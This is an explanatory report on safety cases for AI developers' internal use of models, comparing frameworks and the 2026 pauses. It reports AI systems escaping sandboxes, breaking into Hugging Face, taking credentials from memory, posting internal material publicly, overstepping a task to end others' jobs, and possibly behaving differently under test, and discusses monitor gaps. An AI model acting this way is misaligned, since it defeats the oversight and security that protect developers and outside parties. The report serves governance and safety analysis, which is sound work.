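# What happens when an AI developer cannot make an adequate safety case for using a model internally

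## What is a safety case for internal use, and when does it fall short?

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations have written them for decades, and a regulator has to approve the case before it grants a licence. Developers of highly capable AI models have begun to borrow the method. Some of their policies, and a number of outside proposals, call for a safety case before the developer's own staff and systems may use a new model. A developer that cannot write a convincing one can stop using the model, restrict its use, let its leaders approve it anyway, or change the requirement.

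*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the idea for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current ability. It divides a safety case into four parts, which in plain words are the claim, the setting, the argument and the evidence. The paper sketches a case for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. The claim is that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below 1 in 10 million, and the argument is that the system lacks the ability to do such harm. The setting specifies that the developer must prepare a new case once the model has improved beyond a stated margin.

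A safety case for internal use has the same parts. In an invented example, a company wants its 400 engineers to use a new model as a coding agent, a program that writes, runs and edits code by itself for hours at a time.

| Part | The coding agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next six months, the chance that the agent sabotages the company's AI training code, or copies the model out of the company's control, is below 1 in 10,000. |
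| Setting | 400 engineers use it on company code. The agent cannot change access permissions. A second model reads every session log, and a person approves every change to training code. The case lapses if the company retrains the model or widens its access. |
| Argument | Harm requires a serious attempt by the agent, and the attempt has to get past the safeguards. The chance of an attempt is at most 1 in 100 and the chance that it then succeeds is at most 1 in 200, which makes 1 in 20,000 together. |
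| Evidence | Behaviour tests, a review of training records, a pilot with 20 staff, and exercises in which testers plant sabotage and count how often the safeguards miss it. |

The two-step argument is modeled on one in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed against monitoring and security. It gives its overall estimate in words, as "very low, but higher than for previous models."

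Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the second is the chance of success for the kind of model that would make an attempt. A model able to hide its intentions from testers may also be good at choosing a moment when the monitor will miss it, so both estimates can be wrong for the same reason.

### Why use inside the company carries its own risks

Most early safety policies tied testing to a model's public release, but a powerful model can cause harm before then. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that outsiders can steal the model, an employee can misuse it, or an agent pursuing unintended goals can interfere with research. METR wanted developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also noted that stopping internal use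 ends the risks of that use, but the trained model can still be stolen.

According to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a model used inside the company often has access to training infrastructure, safety tests and security controls that customers' copies do not. Staff may run versions without the public product's safety filters. Few outsiders examine these internal models, which are usually more capable than anything the company sells. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Delaney and colleagues report that such periods have since shortened, but they note that a company may hold back a model that speeds up AI research to avoid helping its competitors. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, go further and expect that a growing number of systems may be used only inside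 the companies that develop them, possibly without ever being released.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how extensively a developer can use a model before announcing it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. By then, Anthropic was already using the model across research, model training and security, in some settings without frequent human interaction.

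The model's progress in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it kept a new model out of its agentic tools for 24 hours while a team ran roughly a dozen checks in parallel. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals (aims of the model's own that conflict with its developer's), and the company lifted the block after research leaders reviewed the findings. Over the following weeks, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. Early versions took credentials from the memory of running programs. One posted internal technical material on a public page. Another was asked by a researcher to end a single evaluation and also ended every user's similar jobs.

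The 24-hour check missed all of the most concerning behaviours, and Anthropic wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed these versions internally. It judged the risk manageable in the end and reported no equally severe misbehaviour from the final version. Both judgments are the company's own, and it did not publish them until 7 April. One critique, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic's policy required it to publish on the risk sooner, citing signs that partners had access well before that date.

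### Who has to prove what

Suppose the coding-agent team tests for a month and finds nothing wrong. That would be enough under a rule that blocks only models shown to be unsafe, but a safety case must also explain why those tests would have exposed a dangerous model. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, with reviewers assuming the system is unsafe until they see convincing arguments otherwise. This requirement blocks many more models than the other rule would, so developers will face delays even with some models that would have done no harm.

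Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview shows the difference between the two standards. It found no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Concluding that the model is safe also requires the premise that the assessment would probably have detected such goals if the model had them. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, singles out the assessment's reliability for examination. It also holds that such assessments are not yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

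A safety case may draw on such background expectations, but they weaken as models change. Anthropic gave less weight than before to the good record of its earlier models because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over its predecessor than previous releases had been.

One objection is that a developer might be confident for sound reasons that nobody can write down. Buhl and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory but find it hard to imagine in practice. The Mythos episode somewhat supports their scepticism. The model was broadly popular with Anthropic's staff in the same weeks that the incidents accumulated, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to its safety.

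### Four ways a case falls short

Sometimes a safety case falls short because the work is unfinished. For example, the sabotage exercises might need three weeks when the engineers want the agent on Monday. Nothing suggests that the safety claim is false, and waiting will probably fix the problem. Anthropic's 24-hour check partly fits this description, since the company later concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier version of the model. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to begin the case during design and training, which leaves less to do at the end.

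When evidence contradicts a safety case, the developer has to fix the fault and test again rather than wait. Suppose the coding-agent argument relies on the agent being unable to obtain credentials its user has withheld, but a tester sees it read some from another program's memory, as early versions of Mythos Preview did. The developer would have to block that access or retrain the model before testing again. The new tests should differ from the old ones, because a fix aimed at one failed test can leave the underlying tendency in place.

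A safety case can also fail when its reasoning is sound, if the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are counted) exceeds the developer's limit. If the company had set its limit at 1 in 100,000, its estimate of 1 in 20,000 would be five times the limit. The natural response is to narrow the use, for instance by removing the agent's access to training code, so that the developer has a smaller claim to defend. A developer could also set two limits, as other industries commonly do. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, risk below the lower limit is acceptable, and the operator must reduce any risk in between as far as is reasonably practicable.

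The available evidence cannot settle some claims either way, partly because rare behaviours are hard to catch in testing. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Mythos Preview's monitored outputs showed attempts to get around restrictions. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 test sessions, a tester needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Anthropic's standard automated audit runs 2,300 sessions per model, which would give roughly a one-in-five chance at that rate. This estimate is rough because the auditing model deliberately steers sessions towards misbehaviour, which improves the odds, but the audit cannot easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the worst incidents occurred.

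The other difficulty, which more sessions would not remove, is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's internal workings suggested that the model privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. Anthropic judged this rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to leave it with a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model. It also acknowledged that it relies increasingly on subjective judgment to assess what the model can do, since the model had reached the ceiling of many objectively scored tests.

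In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for making arguments that go beyond a model's lack of ability, such as the argument that safeguards will contain a capable model or that the model can be trusted. Developing such methods will take new research, and nobody can say when they will be ready.

A developer can mistake one of these conditions for another, sometimes deliberately. It is easier to say that the case needs another month than to admit that nobody knows how to measure something it depends on, but if nobody does, the case will be no stronger after that month. Narrowing the use can occasionally make an undecidable case decidable by changing what the developer has to show. For example, it is much easier to establish whether an agent on a computer with no network connection can send the model's files to a stranger than whether it would try to.

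### What established industries expect

A reviewer can say where a safety case fails only if its steps are laid out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that research on frontier AI safety cases has borrowed the term from older industries but left out much of the method. They work at the University of York in safety assurance, the engineering field concerned with showing that dangerous systems are acceptably safe.

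Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. These mostly begin with a finished model and argue that nobody has found a serious problem with it. In aerospace, they write, the safety case accompanies a system from the start of development until its retirement. It argues that the system is safe to deploy because of particular decisions engineers made throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of that argument.

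The AI literature also treats hazards only partially, because it tends to concentrate on a few catastrophes. Assurance engineers start by systematically identifying what could cause harm, and they keep a log of it. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a lesser fault, such as training a model towards a badly specified goal, counts as a hazard only once the damage would run to billions of dollars.

They also find gaps in the reasoning. In one published template, test evidence sits directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. In established practice, the developer records any remaining risk, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept it or spend more to reduce it. Industry standards such as ISO 26262 for cars help engineers work out what they have to show, but frontier AI has no equivalent yet.

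Without this groundwork, a safety case can become "paper safety", the field's term for a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues see the same worry in AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's criticism. He thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

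There are reasons to discount this criticism somewhat. It applies mostly to research papers and templates, some of which were presented as sketches, and the York researchers acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues had briefly covered the through-life approach. They also expect many of engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. The older practice is not well proven either. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Still, two of the gaps directly affect internal use. If there is no industry standard and nobody is named as the owner of the remaining risk, the company that wants to use the model also sets the limit and judges whether its own argument has met it.

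## What do developers' frameworks say must happen when the argument falls short?

Developers' safety frameworks are published policies that match capabilities to safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the three early frameworks it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards were too weak. Those conditions may not cover internal use, because a company can stop training a model, or decide not to sell it, and still let its staff use it. It therefore matters which activity a framework requires the developer to stop, and what must happen before that activity can resume.

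OpenAI has addressed this in four documents published between April 2025 and November 2026. They cover different activities and give the decision to different people.

### The halt at OpenAI's Critical level

The oldest of the four is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was doing so because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by mid-November, so version 2 still seems to be in force.

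The framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm considerably more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

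If a model reaches High capability, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical capability, the safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If it lacks such safeguards, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

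This clause does require OpenAI to halt, but only until it has specified the safeguards. Specifying a safeguard only means writing down what it must do, so read literally, the clause would let OpenAI restart before building anything. The separate rule about minimising risk during development presumably rules that out. If so, the halt must last until the safeguards work, which would take longer and be harder to predict than the clause suggests.

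The clause also doesn't mention internal use. The heading of the framework's part on Critical models includes "internal use", which suggests that OpenAI meant to cover it, but the paragraphs underneath require safeguards only "during development". A company could comply with this wording by freezing all training while its engineers kept using the latest finished version.

OpenAI had not written a Critical standard when it published the framework. The appendices illustrate safeguards for High models, and the company said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It had not done so when it wrote, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, its first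 model designated at that level, and set out the safeguards it would require. OpenAI therefore chose the standard after it had finished the model.

### Internal use below the Critical level

For models at High, the framework is harder to read. Its general rule requires adequate safeguards before deployment, and the deployments it covers include significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff will use, if they represent a substantial advance in capability. The guidelines for each category are more specific and often ask for less:

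- For cyber capabilities, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment".
- For biological and chemical capabilities, it requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment.
- For self-improvement, it requires security controls and lists nothing else.

If the coding agent for 400 engineers reached High in cybersecurity, the company would have to show that its safeguards could handle a misaligned agent before giving all the engineers access. The pilot with 20 staff would probably be exempt, though the framework gives no figure for "large-scale". If the agent reached High only in self-improvement, the category guidelines would require only security controls, even though the agent edits the company's training code. The general rule might still require more, and OpenAI does not explain which takes precedence.

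Where the requirement applies, OpenAI has to produce something close to a safety case. Its staff compile a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk. To address the risk of misalignment, they can argue that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors and people would catch it in time, or that it lacks the access to do harm. At least one of these claims has to hold for every plausible known route to severe harm. To test the claim about monitors, for example, OpenAI suggests training a deliberately hostile agent and measuring how often the monitors detect it.

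AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment but objected that the sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism seems right about what happens when an argument falls short. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case set a limit of 1 in 10 million, which a reviewer could check an argument against. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" gives no number, so whether an argument fails depends on the judgment of OpenAI's reviewers.

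### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

Those reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under the framework, the CEO or someone the CEO designates appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms.

The group first reads a Capabilities Report, which collects the results of automated tests, and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper study if the tests are inconclusive. If the model has crossed one, the group then reads the Safeguards Report. If it is confident in the safeguards, it recommends deployment. If it is unsure, it can request further evaluation. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend better ones or different conditions of use.

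Further evaluation makes sense when the work is unfinished, and different conditions of use when the residual risk is too high. Neither fits as well when no available evidence can settle whether the argument holds. The group cannot honestly say that it is confident, but it could keep requesting evaluations indefinitely, and the framework sets no point at which it must give up and recommend ending the project. The framework also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk of severe harm.

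The group only makes recommendations. The CEO or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept residual risk, and can decide without the group's participation. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions and can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. A finding that the safeguards are inadequate therefore does not stop anything by itself. It goes to an executive who has a written commitment not to deploy without adequate safeguards but also the authority to judge whether they are adequate.

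OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its requirements if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. This makes some sense for products, because withholding dangerous help protects fewer people if anyone can already get it elsewhere. It makes much less sense for internal use, because a competitor's release does nothing to stop OpenAI's own agent from tampering with OpenAI's training code.

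### A second framework, written for regulators

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework comes closer to a direct rule on internal use. If the residual risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the risk is within those levels, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This suggests that a model above the limit cannot get that approval, though OpenAI does not say so directly.

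However, the framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to internal deployment, where the concern is a model getting around human oversight. Most of the framework might not apply to a model that the company never released.

OpenAI borrows a useful practice from safety cases by recording why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning, much as the coding-agent case lapses if the company retrains the model. But if something undermines the reasoning for a model covered by the EU rules, OpenAI's stated response is to reassess the risk and update a report. The framework does not require OpenAI to suspend the model's use in the meantime.

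### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI began using the term "safety case" for its own training in September 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that rewards a model for performing tasks well. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new generation of models behaves unpredictably, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

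The review procedure is stricter than the one in the Preparedness Framework. 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) described the steps in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another member of the team then looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

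With the veto, a single reviewer's doubts are enough to stop training, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. It is unclear how this fits with the older framework, which gives the CEO authority over all final decisions. OpenAI wants the research leaders in charge of a run to answer for its safety case, with the results counting in their performance reviews, so one of the people with a veto may also be responsible for finishing the run and be less detached than the other reviewers. That probably makes the head of safety's veto more important.

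The guidelines also cover safety arguments that fail after training has begun. According to Bu, if a newly discovered security flaw or similar problem could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI should activate a plan to pause every affected run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. Even if the model has done nothing wrong, an unanswered alert shows that part of the safety argument no longer holds, because a monitor only provides protection if someone reads its warnings.

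OpenAI had already adopted a related rule in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring behind this rule adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Constantin noted that OpenAI had applied this monitoring to all of Astra's tool use since 7 August, weeks before release, so the rule seems to have covered internal use as well as training.

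The September guidelines do not go that far. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported OpenAI's caveat that they cover RL training but not internal or external deployment. If the coding agent had already finished training, the 400 engineers could keep using it under these guidelines even if the argument failed. Some of the guidelines do apply to internal use. According to Bu, OpenAI should keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do in internal deployment, as well as in RL training and evaluation. 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), reported that OpenAI should also be able to trace everything it has used a misaligned model for, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that it can remove the effects.

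It is also uncertain how much of this OpenAI now does. The company described the guidelines as recommendations that it was putting into practice and expected to revise. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought they might not be enough but would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI implemented them in full.

### Reviews between stages

Seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes a requirement that does apply to internal use. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. At each stage, the company judges whether its protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

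A model can reach much more once it is deployed internally. During research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) with no live internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), reports that staff can let an internally deployed model use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring, the two things developers find hardest to establish in a safety case.

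A model that fails the review cannot be used more widely than it already is. For the coding agent, researchers could keep experimenting with it in a sandbox but could not give it to 400 engineers for everyday work. The consequence would therefore be closer to a limit on use than to a complete pause. OpenAI has also built what it calls a Control Room, which IT之家 reported can cut off further model output in research work within 35 seconds of a stop order.

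The November post is less definite than the Preparedness Framework about who decides. OpenAI wrote in the post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, whereas under the framework the group reviews every deployment in scope. The post may just be loosely worded, but it could also mean that the teams running the model settle many of these reviews themselves.

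Neither post has the formal status of a framework. Changes to the Preparedness Framework must go through the Safety Advisory Group and then to leadership. OpenAI presented the September guidelines as early thinking and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. Until it publishes that framework, OpenAI can change its most specific rules about failed safety arguments more easily than it can change the Preparedness Framework.

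### Google DeepMind's approval clause

Google DeepMind's policy also relies on approval. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' policies as of 2025, quotes a clause that applies when a model reaches an alert threshold, a warning level in the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. The company then draws up a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. The clause gives three councils within Google and Google DeepMind as examples.

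A council could approve a sensible plan whose safeguards will take months to build, so approving a plan is different from accepting an argument that the model is safe. The clause sets no consequence for a refusal and does not specify whether staff may keep using the model while the councils deliberate. It also does not specify which councils must agree, since it lists them only as examples.

The table sets these clauses beside the corresponding one in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026.

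| Developer and text | Trigger | What the developer must show | Stated consequence of failure | Who decides | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, High | A model reaches High in one of three categories | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No deployment; the category guidelines mention internal use only for large-scale use of cyber-capable models | CEO or designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | How low the risk must be; what counts as large-scale |
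| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, Critical | A model reaches Critical | The same, during development too | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same | Whether internal use stops; whether the safeguards must already work |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Risk assessment of a covered model | Residual risk within acceptable levels | No deployment without further safeguards | Refers to the Preparedness Framework | Which internal uses it covers |
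| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines | A frontier RL run is to start or continue | A structured safety argument, tested by a dissent report | The run stops if one reviewer vetoes it, or pauses if an alert goes unanswered | Several senior leaders, each with a veto | Internal use of a trained model |
| OpenAI, November 2026 post | A model is to move to the next stage | Protections sufficient for its capabilities and access | The model stays at its current stage | OpenAI, with possible review by the Safety Advisory Group | Whether that group must take part |
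| Google DeepMind, 2025 clause | A model reaches an alert threshold | A response plan | None stated in the clause | "Appropriate" governance bodies | Use of the model before approval or after a refusal |
| Anthropic, 2025 clause (since replaced) | Risk from models pursuing misaligned goals | An "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | None stated in the clause | High-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body | What counts as acceptable |

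## What does pausing involve, and what did the pauses of 2026 show?

A developer that decides to pause still has to choose which activity to stop. The company could withdraw the coding agent from the 400 engineers and leave everything else running. It could let them keep asking the model questions but take away its tools, so that the model could suggest a command but not run it. It could stop evaluations of the model's abilities and behavior, the RL training that is producing the next version, or the pre-training of a successor (the earlier stage in which a model learns by predicting text). Or it could hold back the release to customers.

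Each kind of pause removes a different risk. Cancelling a release prevents customers from misusing the product, but if staff still use the agent, it can tamper with the company's training code. Withdrawing it from staff removes that risk, but models also use tools and networks during RL training and evaluations, where they can also do harm. Stopping evaluations is awkward because the developer needs the results to decide whether it can safely resume.

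OpenAI paused work on its most capable models several times between July and October 2026. Each pause followed an incident or a security finding and stopped only some activities.

### The halt after the Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and then, on 20 July, shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are closed-off software environments in which programs run.

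OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described a wider halt. The company had paused inference by frontier models in its research clusters, the linked computers on which it trains and tests models, wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Inference means running a model to produce output. RL training depends on it because the model has to attempt a task before the developer can reward the result, so a halt to inference also stops much of this training.

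Research that needed neither code nor the internet could continue. OpenAI did not mention withdrawing models from staff, so they could presumably keep using finished models for everyday work outside the research clusters.

OpenAI lifted the halt in stages. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then assessed whether each workload (a computing job, such as a training run or an evaluation) could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. OpenAI made these decisions itself. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting its new security standards but gave no figures.

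In safety-case terms, OpenAI had relied on the claim that its closed environments would contain the agents, and the incident contradicted it. OpenAI rebuilt the environments because waiting would not have made the claim true. IT之家 later reported that OpenAI had concluded that sandboxes alone cannot contain highly capable models.

### Two weeks without RL training and a longer hold on the largest run

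OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause did not cover all RL training. In its September post on Astra, OpenAI described it as covering "certain frontier training", including some of Astra's.

The company used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, have testers attack them and extend its monitoring. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had left some other training and inference with tools unmonitored. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, it now requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools.

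When the two weeks ended, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold. It continued with smaller training runs and evaluations to observe how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Smaller runs are a sensible way to get evidence at lower risk, but some behaviours may appear only in the large run.

OpenAI went ahead with the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place, a judgment it made itself. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

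OpenAI did not describe the extra alignment evidence it had wanted before starting the large run, but it did publish some alignment evidence about Astra. It had built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the July incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests in which it was told to develop exploits, while Astra never tried.

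This is encouraging evidence about Astra, but less direct evidence about the large run, which was training future versions that could behave differently. A test modelled on one incident also reveals little about other kinds of failure.

### The security bar for Astra

A separate pause began on 7 August. After several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused only the internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would be slower until the right safeguards were in place, as the Preparedness Framework requires.

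OpenAI described the new standard in more detail on 18 August. The company required stronger isolation for workloads that ran model-written code and for software that a model's output might compromise. It had also separated riskier workloads from the internet so that a single break-in would not give access to the internet or another internal network. It was developing automated attacks, run by its own models, to test these barriers continuously. The strictest level applied to all work with Astra and to every other cyber-related workload.

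An Astra workload could resume once staff had moved it to an environment that met the bar. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which partly addresses the problem that ending a pause requires evaluations. A significant number of workloads were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI's September post has no date for clearing the last of them.

In that post, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The framework calls for halting development when a Critical model lacks adequate safeguards, so OpenAI never announced a period in which that rule applied to Astra. During the 25 days between the two posts, Astra's Critical status was unconfirmed, and OpenAI slowed its development without stopping it. The company deserves some credit for acting before it had confirmed the finding. But the episode does not show how OpenAI would apply the halt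 clause to a model it had already designated Critical and could not yet make safe.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the Astra delay may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic's earlier 24-hour block on Mythos Preview concerned misaligned goals instead.

### The 11-day halt in September

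Just over three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model in training got past its environment's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI's monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and there was confusion about whether it should have been stopped. OpenAI shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

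If OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August applied to this alert, the run continued for about five times as long as it should have. The later guideline on unanswered alerts would not have helped by itself, because someone had acknowledged this one.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and inference involving tools for its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but IT之家's date of 20 September fits better with an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October.

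This pause appears to have been the broadest of the four. OpenAI later announced that it had resumed both RL training and "internal inference", so its staff had probably lost the use of its most capable models, at least for work with tools. The word "internal" suggests that the pause did not affect customers. If the coding agent had run on one of the paused models, the 400 engineers would have had to do without it, though they could presumably have used an older model.

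Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that some got out and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also barred internet access for frontier training.

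OpenAI concluded from these tests only that it had found no way onto the internet that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. There could still be a difficult route that the monitors would miss, or an easy one that they would notice. If a model took the easy route, safety would depend on somebody stopping it quickly after the alert, which had not happened in September.

OpenAI again decided for itself when to restart, and it announced the decision only on 23 October, three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system the day before. The reviewers had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have left hundreds of agent actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all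 the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The pilot showed that outside reviewers could find weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that the company had missed. It took place earlier in the year and did not assess the October restart, so it cannot settle whether OpenAI was right to resume.

News of the restart also seems to have spread slowly. Around two months after training resumed, Infocom, a Greek technology site, reported that the news site TechCrunch had asked OpenAI whether the pause was still in force.

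OpenAI signed agreements for closer outside scrutiny on 16 November, more than six weeks after it had restarted training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run.

### What the pauses covered and what they cost

The table compares the four pauses by activity. "Not mentioned" means OpenAI's descriptions of the pause do not mention that activity, which may or may not have continued.

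| Activity | After the July incident | RL pause and hold on the largest run | Astra, from 7 August | After the September incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Probably stopped where controls fell short | Probably stopped for the most capable models, at least with tools |
| Research inference with tools | Stopped if it could run code or reach the internet | Some continued under new controls | Stopped where controls fell short | Stopped for the most capable models |
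| Evaluations | Stopped if they needed such tools | Smaller ones continued | Some stopped, some continued | Stopped for the most capable models |
| RL training | Partly stopped | Stopped for two weeks on models intended for deployment; largest run held until 28 August | Some stopped, some continued | Stopped for the most capable models |
| Pre-training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Unclear |
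| Release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Delayed | Not mentioned |

Pre-training is the most notable gap. It involves little of the tool use that caused trouble in July and September, so there was less immediate reason to stop it. But if it continued, OpenAI may have ended a pause with a more capable model to make safe, which matters for whether such stops count as pausing development.

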